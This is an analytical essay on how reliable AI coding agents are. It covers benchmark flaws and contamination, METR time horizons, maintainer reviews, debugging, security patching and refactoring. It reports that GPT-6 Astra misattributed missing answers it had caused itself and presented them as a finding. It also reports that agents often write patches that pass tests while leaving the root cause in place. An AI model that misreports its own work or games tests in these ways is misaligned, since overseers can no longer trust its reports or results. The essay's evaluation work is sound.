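
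Benchmark scores are harder to interpret than they seem. A score of 80% could mean that the agent fails on a fifth of ordinary issues, or that a fifth of the tasks are unfair and it solves all the rest. The agent may also solve much less than 80% of the tasks, if the tests miss some of its mistakes. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and found evidence of unfair tasks and of missed mistakes.

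### Strict tests, thin tests and remembered answers

OpenAI reviewed the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its older model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and a second team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, for people and models alike.

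The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the problem description didn't mention. In one task, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wanted its diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The original fix included a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests check any diagrams.

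In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered work that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library sympy describes one missing solution to an equation, but the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests check all three. OpenAI's models often failed the tests because they fixed only the issue in the description.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a model had already struggled with, so little can be inferred from it about the other 362. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had reached. Flawed tests could therefore explain many of the best models' remaining failures.

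OpenAI also found some of the successes suspect. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the issue didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the release notes of a later Django version and predicted that hidden tests would check for it.

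This is an example of contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the questions or answers later used to test it. The risk is high with public projects because the code, the fix and the discussion are all online. To find out how common it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for details they could have learned only in training. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some original fixes or exact wording from some problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

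OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways. In the first review, agents inspected each project and ran its tests, then a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 tasks as broken. In the second, five engineers studied each task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

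As in the earlier audit, many of these tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements. But this audit also found thin tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete change can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review by agents put the figure at 4.1%. Thin tests were less likely to appear in the earlier audit because OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed, and models tend to pass thin tests.

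If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken and the best model passes 80.3%, then the broken tasks it passes make up at least 10% of the benchmark, though OpenAI doesn't say this. On some of them, the model's solution may have happened to meet an unstated requirement. On others, the model may have reproduced a fix from its training data, although OpenAI found contamination to be rarer and milder on this benchmark. On the rest, the tests may have accepted wrong or incomplete code.

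### Why errors that cancel in a score still matter

Strict tests lower a score, while thin tests and contamination raise it. These effects don't cancel out for a team that wants to merge whatever passes, though they might roughly cancel for someone comparing two models.

Suppose that a share c of an agent's changes are correct. The tests wrongly reject a share s of the correct ones, and wrongly accept a share t of the incorrect ones. The agent's score is then

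score = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)t

If c is 80%, s is 10% and t is 40%, the score is 72% + 8% = 80%. This matches the agent's true success rate only because the two kinds of test error happen to cancel out. A team that merged every passing change would still have one wrong change in every ten. Removing the strict tests would barely lower that share, since 8 of every 88 passing changes would still be wrong.

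Such a team therefore needs to know what share of passing changes are wrong, and a benchmark score doesn't include that. The passing changes have to be checked again by another method. One method is to generate new tests that compare each change with the original fix. The audit of 877 patches described earlier did this, but left most of the hand-checked cases undecided. The other method is to ask the project's maintainers.

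### What maintainers would merge

METR asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI models. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for more work and gave the main reason.

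METR mixed the AI models' changes with 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. It told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not who or what had written each one. The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human fixes (68%), rejecting about a third of the changes that a reviewer on the same project had once approved.

METR used that figure, 68%, to correct for the reviewers' strictness. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, METR counts this as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

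The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. METR also found that merge rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant if the calculation includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, and others because they resolved it but broke other code. They rejected the rest for poor quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions, so not every rejected change was a false pass. Gu and colleagues' argument about design implies that quality matters even when changes are merged without review, because clumsy code makes later changes harder for whoever has to make them. A supporter of unreviewed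 merging could reply that conventions, at least, matter less if no person is going to read the code. Quality also accounts for a good part of the improvement METR saw. Claude Opus 4 passed hardly more reviews than its predecessor, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved the quality.

The reviews were easier than real ones in some ways and harder in others. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. But the maintainers couldn't run automatic checks, because the old versions of the projects no longer supported them, so they looked for bugs by reading the code. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes. The original fixes in METR's sample were also small, altering about 17 lines on average.

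A bigger limitation is that each model had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor whose change needs work gets comments and tries again, and an agent can do that too. METR says better instructions could probably fix many of the problems, and that it isn't claiming the models were incapable of passing review. Monperrus's proposal includes several reviewing agents, and METR's models had none, so the study is better evidence about merging on tests alone than about his scheme. The newest model tested came out in September 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. The 24-point gap therefore can't be used as an estimate for agents at the end of 2026, though it would be worth repeating the comparison with them.

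METR also checked whether the tests rejected correct patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, and METR found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that overly strict tests were common. But METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI looked only at problems its model often failed, which are more likely to have such tests.

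### Measuring difficulty in human time

A pass rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, and benchmarks get easier to beat as models improve. METR addresses this mainly by measuring difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed 50% of the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the person's working time, not the model's. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

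To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to attempt the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, but they've never seen the code before. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the curve in a post on its modelling choices, and it can be written as

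P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)^β)

Here, t is the human time for a task, h50 is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h50, that probability is one half.

In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) gives METR's latest results. Public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

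The growth is better established than any single horizon. In March 2026, after correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had few tasks that long, although it had just raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It also had to estimate the human time for many of the long tasks, because nobody had completed them under timed conditions. Without the tasks that METR had published, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

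*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon also depends on how the work is graded. When METR applied the same method to its maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes if success was judged by automatic tests and about 8 minutes if it was judged by the maintainers. METR warned that the tasks covered too narrow a range of lengths for precise results.

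### From half the time to 99 times in 100

A 50% horizon measures capability, not reliability. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and with both figures its curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Solving the formula for the length of task at which the model succeeds with probability p gives

h_p = h50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 99% it's 1/99. Since log 99 / log 4 is about 3.3, β drops out:

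h99 ≈ h50 × (h80 / h50)^3.3

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reported in August 2025 that METR had put GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is about 0.18, which raised to the power 3.3 gives about 0.0036. Multiplying the 50% horizon by this gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. The first two rows below show this calculation for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The third uses a variant that METR tried, which scored Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes.

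| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | about 30 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 20 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no failures under 15 minutes | about 9 h | just over 2 h | about 4 minutes |

The 99% horizons in the first two rows are too sensitive to a few odd failures on easy tasks to prove that agents can be trusted with nothing longer than half a minute's work. Such failures are enough to flatten the whole curve, and the 99% figure depends on its flattest part. In the third row, changing only the results on the shortest tasks makes the 99% horizon about twelve times as long, while the 50% horizon falls by a quarter. Opus 4.6 is also the stronger model at 50% and 80%, yet the calculation makes it slightly worse at 99%.

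METR declines to report a 99% horizon for much the same reason. Measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Broken tasks would also distort the result more. The task set that METR used in March 2026 included 66 tasks from its collection of very short ones. If one of them were impossible, no model could score above 98.5% on that group.

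Another problem is that the curve assumes difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A calculation that starts from horizons of an hour or more and ends in seconds relies on the assumption across that whole range.

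People might not do well on this measure either. METR mentions research suggesting that they fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Someone who fails that often on the easiest work has little or no 99% horizon. Most software companies manage with such people by checking their work.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the ones it measures, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success became less reliable on longer tasks as steeply as GPT-5 does, its 99% horizon would be about 6 minutes. With the slope of Opus 4.6, it would be about 45 seconds. If that horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach an eight-hour working day in two to three years. Both the starting point and the assumption of steady growth could be badly wrong, but this rough estimate does show that a 27-hour horizon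 at 50% success is far from a day's work done correctly 99 times in 100, and that the gap may close fairly soon.

A team deciding what to delegate also needs to know how predictable the failures are. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only with the mixed group. A team that could recognise the first third in advance could delegate those tasks with much more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify.

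### Work that a computer can't grade

All the horizons above come from tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

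In its November update, METR added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR found that models are improving on such tasks too, but from a lower starting point than in coding. Neither task involves repairing a program, but software engineers also have to decide whether a test measures the right thing, and Crosley thinks people will keep that part of the job.

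The writer Ramez Naam goes further and argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. His benchmark figures are estimates that other people converted from Epoch's index, not METR's own measurements, so part of each ratio may come from the conversion. Some internal requests may also be impossible to complete, an objection he discusses. A gap in this direction fits METR's maintainer study and its earlier finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

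Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own employees' work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. People graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly level on Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on this work, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

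A score of 65% here means that the work met 65% of the points on the graders' list and that Epoch would have sent it back. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains this in its account of the October round, where the best of the earlier models also scored 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, so the results probably understate how well they would fix a clearly described bug. Models can also improve quickly. Epoch dropped one test task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

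In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra didn't trace this back to its own setting, and reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the other models could do.

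## Debugging: finding the cause or silencing the symptom

GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch AI's experiment was a debugging failure, because the model never connected the symptom with its cause. Programmers usually debug by reproducing the failure, locating the code responsible, forming and testing a hypothesis about the cause, changing the code, and confirming that the change works. A coding agent follows much the same steps, and it can go wrong at any of them and still finish with a passing test.

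### A crash, two patches and one more test

Suppose a shop's program adds items to a bill. Prices arrive as text, and the program has to turn them into numbers. In Python, `None` stands for a missing value.

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text.isdigit():
        return int(text)
    return None

def add_item(total, text):
    price = parse_price(text)
    return total + price
```

The program crashes when a customer buys a sofa priced at "1,200". Because of the comma, `isdigit` returns false, so `parse_price` returns `None`, and Python can't add `None` to a number. The error message points to the last line of `add_item`, but the mistake is in `parse_price`. Working from the error message, an agent writes a test that fails if the program crashes:

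```python
def test_no_crash():
    add_item(50, "1,200")
```

Either of these patches makes the test pass:

```python
# Patch 1: return early
def add_item(total, text):
    price = parse_price(text)
    if price is None:
        return total
    return total + price

# Patch 2: accept the comma
def parse_price(text):
    text = text.replace(",", "")
    if text.isdigit():
        return int(text)
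    return None
```

With Patch 1, the customer gets the sofa for nothing. The crash would have brought a complaint the same day, but the shop may not notice an unbilled sofa until it does its accounts. A second test separates the two patches:

```python
def test_total():
    assert add_item(50, "1,200") == 1250
```

Patch 1 returns 50 and fails, while Patch 2 returns 1250. Whoever writes this test has to know the right total, which isn't in the error message. An early return can be correct, for example if the shop leaves the price blank for free samples and the code should skip them. So to judge Patch 1, a reader has to find out where the empty value came from.

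### Overfitting in early repair systems and in agents

Automatic repair systems were producing patches like Patch 1 long before language models could write code. GenProg, which appeared in 2009, made many edited variants of a faulty program and tested each, searching for one that passed both the tests the bug had broken and the tests that already worked. Such generate-and-test systems found many passing patches, but most of those that Qi and colleagues examined in 2015 were wrong, according to *ComPass* (2026). Some of the test set-ups were faulty too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that in one, for PHP, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. For two later systems, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, so a search that stopped at the first passing patch could easily stop at a wrong one.

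Researchers call a patch overfitted if it satisfies the tests that guided the repair but not the requirement those tests were meant to check, which is a kind of false pass. One early study also found overfitting in patches written by novice programmers.

Coding agents often write the tests that guide their repairs, so one misreading of a bug report can affect both the patch and the test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment that measured this effect on 449 tasks. Among first patches that passed the generated tests, 22% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% of those from GPT-4o failed tests that the models hadn't seen. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, each had 22 more patches that passed them. But the number that passed the generated tests and failed the unseen ones rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so most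 of the apparent improvement was false.

How an agent works also matters. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. In 17–26% of the tasks SWE-agent patched, the patch passed the agent's own test but failed the real ones, compared with 4–5% for Agentless.

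All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are out of date, but overfitting persists. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) sorted language models' wrong repairs by type and found that 16.38% passed every developer-written test using a narrow rule for the observed failure.

### Reproducing the failure

Agents often begin by writing a short test that triggers the failure, so that they can try out ideas quickly. Even a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' fix, may still accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also describes SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests against a pool of more than 82,000 other patches. The best set-up wrote tests that distinguished the faulty program from the developers' fix on 59% of 619 tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct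 patch in the pool and rejected every wrong one on only 9% of tasks.

That standard is strict, since a single misjudged patch fails the whole task, and the benchmark labels patches as correct or incorrect using existing tests, which have flaws. Still, the gap between 59% and 9% helps explain how an agent can write a test, see it fail, make it pass and still produce an incorrect patch.

Checking whether a suspected bug is real also takes work, and language models report many of them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

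### Locating the fault and testing a hypothesis

Some of the hardest bugs to locate occur in distributed systems, which run on many computers that coordinate over a network. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real bugs from 11 such systems. The agent gets the bug report, any logs that came with it, and the code from before the fix. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, usually only a few lines each, but doesn't have to repair them. Three annotators marked the faulty blocks for each bug by studying the real fix.

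GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 86% of the faulty files but only 73% of the faulty blocks. More than half of the blocks it named weren't faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well.

Results depended heavily on the bug report. When a report had no stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when a program crashes) but named the faulty function, GPT-6 Astra found 95% of the blocks. It found 66% when the report had no stack trace and named none of the faulty code, which was the case for 42 of the 120 bugs. With such a report, an agent has to reason back from a symptom instead of starting to read at the right place.

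Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "tunnel vision". Agents tended to settle on the first plausible explanation and keep pursuing it. Success usually depended on looking in the right place at the start. In a sample of 80 successful runs, only nine ended with a diagnosis outside the first two files the agent had opened.

Small choices could determine where an agent looked. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, the decisive error was in a log file that successful and failed runs both opened early. The successful runs searched the file for "Exception" and found the error. The failed runs read particular lines or searched for messages about the machines electing a leader, and found irrelevant errors. For 14 of the 120 bugs, the share of faulty blocks that GPT-6 Astra found varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts.

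Testing a hypothesis would expose many of these mistakes, but there is often no quick test for whether a block of code caused an incident across several machines. Even when agents could run the system, some tried to recreate the whole incident and gave up, when a small test of one component might have been enough. A bad diagnosis may be worse than none. In a pilot on six bugs, too few to settle the matter, repair agents edited the faulty block in half of their attempts with a good diagnosis, in 11% with none, and never with a poor one.

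### Changing the code: 212 human commits, rewritten

An agent can find the right place to make a fix and still make the wrong edit. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a case in the spelling checker hunspell where an agent identified the correct location and then patched a wrong one nearby.

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied this step almost in isolation. They took 212 commits (saved changes), 187 of them bug fixes, that people had made to eight open-source C programs, and had language models write replacements. Each model received the file, the function's name and the original description of the change, so it had little need to search for the code to change. The researchers put each model's version into the program and ran an automatic code analyser and, where they could, the project's tests. Two doctoral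 students then independently inspected every patch.

Success rates ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the project and the model. GPT-4o, the best of the three models overall, got 56 of the 187 bug fixes right (30%), although a typical human fix changed only four lines. In one bug, the program released memory and then used it in an error message. The human fix moved the error message ahead of the release, which none of the three models managed to do.

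These models were well behind the best available at the time. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other two were small enough to run on a laptop. Each model had one attempt and couldn't run the program or read an error message, because the researchers deliberately left out the loop that makes a model into an agent. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how well a current agent would do.

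The study's evidence about tests is less dated. The researchers could run the video software FFmpeg's own tests on 56 of GPT-4o's patches, and all 56 passed. But the inspectors judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the patches that passed were wrong. Developers often hadn't added a test for the bug they were fixing, so a patch that did nothing about the bug could still pass. A stronger model would write better patches, but the same tests would be no better at detecting bad ones.

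### Confirming a fix when the test is an attack

Security flaws are useful for studying the last step because anyone can repeat a working attack. A common check is whether the attack works before the patch, fails after it, and works again once the patch is removed. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that all 23 patches passed this check, but cautions that the result doesn't measure whether the patches are correct. Patch 1 would also pass this check, since removing the early return brings the crash back.

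The largest trial of automatic security repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching for flaws and patching them without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The systems found 54, patched 43, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

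*PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked patches by hand after the competition, so blocking the attack and passing the project's tests wasn't enough. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team reports that it submitted patches for 42 flaws and received credit for 31, though the patches had passed its automatic checks.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later tried two simpler agents on the same planted flaws, giving them a working attack and the crash report for each. One agent, the August 2025 version of Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but experts judged 20 of these patches wrong (38%). For the other agent, they judged 26 of 57 wrong (46%). Among the finalists with high accuracy, 16–21% of patches were wrong. These finalists all did further checking, by replaying several different attacks, running the patched program on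 large numbers of generated inputs, or having a model criticise the patch.

Many of the wrong patches resembled Patch 1. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error the project's tests didn't check for.

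Agents did well when the crash report directly identified the cause and the fix was standard, such as checking a length before copying data. There were seven flaws, all in Java programs, that neither the finalists nor the two simpler agents could patch. Four of these were endless loops, which could be reproduced, but a program that hangs leaves much less evidence of where the problem began than one that crashes.

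Newer models still leave some flaws only partly fixed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent, complex flaws for the password-manager company 1Password. More than half of the attempts failed to fix the flaw fully, as Underhill reports in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026). The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added guard code that passed the tests but missed the root cause. The standard was strict, since a patch had to block every known attack without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. Results on six difficult flaws may not hold for ordinary ones.

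A larger study points the same way. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one agent to attack programs with 101 known flaws and another to patch them. Once a patch blocked the first attack, the attacking agent looked for a different attack on the same flaw. It found one in 41% of runs, and the patching agent then had to block that too. Of the attacks that neither agent had seen and that the project's official fix stops, a single pass by Claude Code blocked 78%, and the two-agent system's final patches blocked 85%.

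That 78% may be compatible with 1Password's result, though it sounds much better. If a flaw can be attacked in three ways and a patch has an independent 78% chance of blocking each, it blocks all three only about 47% of the time.

People also write incomplete fixes. The Java library plexus-utils, which unpacks archives, had a flaw that let an archive write files outside the chosen folder. The official fix in 2016 checked that each file's path began with the path of that folder. With `/tmp/x/target` as the folder, the check correctly rejected a file in `/tmp/x` but accepted one in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`, because that path begins with the same characters. The project fixed this more than nine years later.

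Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested their two-agent system against attacks that still worked after the official fixes, and it blocked 62.5% of them. A benchmark that treats the official fix as the standard of correctness can therefore accept an incomplete patch. The result doesn't show that agents patch better than people, because the researchers selected attacks that the human fixes had failed to stop.

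### When the failure won't repeat

Agents are most dependable when a failure can be reproduced on demand, the evidence points close to the cause, and someone can check for the right result as well as the absence of a crash. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how success falls as the first two conditions weaken. It tested ten models on repairing 60 bugs from distributed systems and checked each repair with a hidden test. Across the ten models, the success rate was 68% for bugs that a particular input triggers within a single process (one running program), 48% for bugs that involved several processes, and 31% for the 31 hardest bugs, many of which depended on the exact order of events across machines.

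The best model on that hardest group, Claude Opus 4.6, repaired 52%. It has several successors, so current rates are probably higher. SWE-bench Verified scores were a poor guide to performance on this group. Six of the models scored within seven points of one another on that benchmark, but their results on the hardest group spanned 42 points.

Timing-dependent bugs complicate every step of debugging. For example, a program may fail only when one part reads a value just before another part updates it. A standard way to locate faults is to compare the code that runs in failing tests with the code that runs in passing ones. *ConFL* (2026) points out that this works poorly for timing-dependent bugs because the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next.

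Confirming a fix is harder still. Suppose a bug occurs once in 1,000 runs. A patch that does nothing still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs in a row, so a team needs roughly that many clean runs to be fairly confident in a fix. Even then, the patch may only have made the failure rarer, perhaps by adding a short delay. If the bug now occurs once in 100,000 runs, all 3,000 runs will succeed about 97% of the time. The team would see the symptom disappear and have no reason to suspect that the cause was still there.

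When a running service fails, engineers may have only an alarm and a mass of logs and measurements, and they can't always recreate the incident. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found that simple set-ups around a language model diagnosed such incidents better than agents that specialists had designed for the task. This suggests that general models are now good enough that elaborate procedures hinder them, but it doesn't show that they're dependable. The paper cites a benchmark of company IT work, by Artificial Analysis and IBM, on which leading models scored below 50%.

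Better evidence about a bug can partly make up for not having a way to reproduce it. Yan and colleagues repeated their experiment with a short file added for each bug, containing material such as logs, stack traces, or reports from tools that detect badly timed access to shared data. On the hardest group, the models' combined success rate rose from 31% to 50%. For timing-dependent bugs it rose from 30% to 75%, although the group contained only four of them. Some files also included notes on suspicious parts of the code, so part of the gain may have come from diagnosis already done for the models.

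DARPA's competition also provides the closest evidence on whether agents benefit from debuggers, the tools programmers use to pause a program and inspect its state. Four of the seven finalists let their patching agents examine the running program with a debugger or a similar tool, but the results don't separate the effect of these tools from that of everything else the teams built.

Accurate evidence can still mislead a model. A test of the database Kvrocks failed because disk use had grown by more than 512 MB. The real fault was in the code that copies data to other machines, where a task had got stuck while writing to a network connection. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the test's output, noticed that 512 MB was also the default size limit of one of the database's internal logs. The match was a coincidence, but the model spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code.

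## Refactoring: changing the structure without changing the behaviour

Unlike a bug fix, a refactoring must preserve what the program does. This makes it a strict test of reliability, because the program already works and altering even one result in a thousand is a failure, however tidy the new code is. Comparing the new program's results with the old one's can reveal changes in behaviour, but it can't show whether the structure has improved. A team that merges refactorings without reading them therefore accepts some risk of regressions for a benefit that is hard to measure.

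### What counts as observable

Fowler's definition protects "observable behavior" but leaves open who is observing. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, ran into this question when they had GPT-5.1 rewrite short Java programs to make them more readable. In a few cases the model changed a function's return type from `ArrayList`, a particular kind of list, to the more general `List`. With a function that lists leap years, the change would look like this:

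```java
// Before
static ArrayList<Integer> leapYears(int from, int to)

// After
static List<Integer> leapYears(int from, int to)
```

Both versions return the same years in the same order. Many Java programmers prefer the second, which leaves them free to switch to another kind of list later. But suppose another part of the program contains this line:

```java
ArrayList<Integer> years = leapYears(1900, 2000);
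```

The line no longer compiles. If every caller is in the same project, the edit is harmless, because the compiler reports each such line and an agent can correct it in seconds. If the function belongs to a published library, the edit is an error, because the callers are in other people's programs, which the agent can't see. A program built with the old version may crash when it runs with the new one, because Java looks up a compiled function by its return type as well as its name and inputs.

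Peitek and colleagues accepted the change as a reasonable generalisation. They also accepted reworded error messages, which had broken tests that checked for the exact wording. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a monitoring program that searches the logs for the old phrase would stop sending alerts.

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, an "observable contract" that covers whatever a caller can see, including return types and command-line options, and leaves everything else free to change. Its hidden tests compare the results, errors, printed output and exit codes of the old and new programs. If `leapYears` were part of such a contract, the change to `List` would break the contract. One study could therefore record an edit as a success while another records the same edit as a failure.

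Speed is also part of a program's observable behaviour, though ordinary tests seldom check it. Wang and colleagues asked six agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to make existing programs faster without changing what they did. In 19.3% of 1,080 runs, the new program passed every behaviour test but was slower than the original. Some lost only about 5% of their speed, but one image parser became about 30 times slower. An agent asked only to tidy the code has less reason to measure speed than these agents did.

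### Fixed rules and free rewriting

Code editors could refactor automatically long before language models existed. The programmer picks a refactoring from a menu, and the editor checks its preconditions, the conditions under which it is safe. If they hold, the editor applies a fixed transformation. Here is a case where one of them doesn't hold:

```java
class Invoice {
    int total = 0;

    void addItem(int price, int quantity) {
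        int t = price * quantity;
        total = total + t;
    }
}
```

If someone renames the local variable `t` to `total` for clarity, the program will still compile. But `total` inside `addItem` will now refer to that local variable, and the invoice's own total will stay at zero. A rename tool checks for this kind of clash before editing, and refuses or warns if it finds one.

A language model writes the new version as text, and nothing forces it to check whether a name is already taken. But it can attempt changes that refactoring tools don't offer. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench ProMax* that existing tools don't support 61 of 100 kinds of refactoring that researchers have identified. A model can also suggest a better name for a badly named variable, which a fixed rule can't do.

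The refactoring tools in code editors also have bugs, since a precondition can be missing or wrong. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, covers work on finding such bugs automatically in editors including Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. But a tool's bug is repeatable, so its developers can fix it once for everybody, whereas a model may make a mistake on one run and avoid it on the next.

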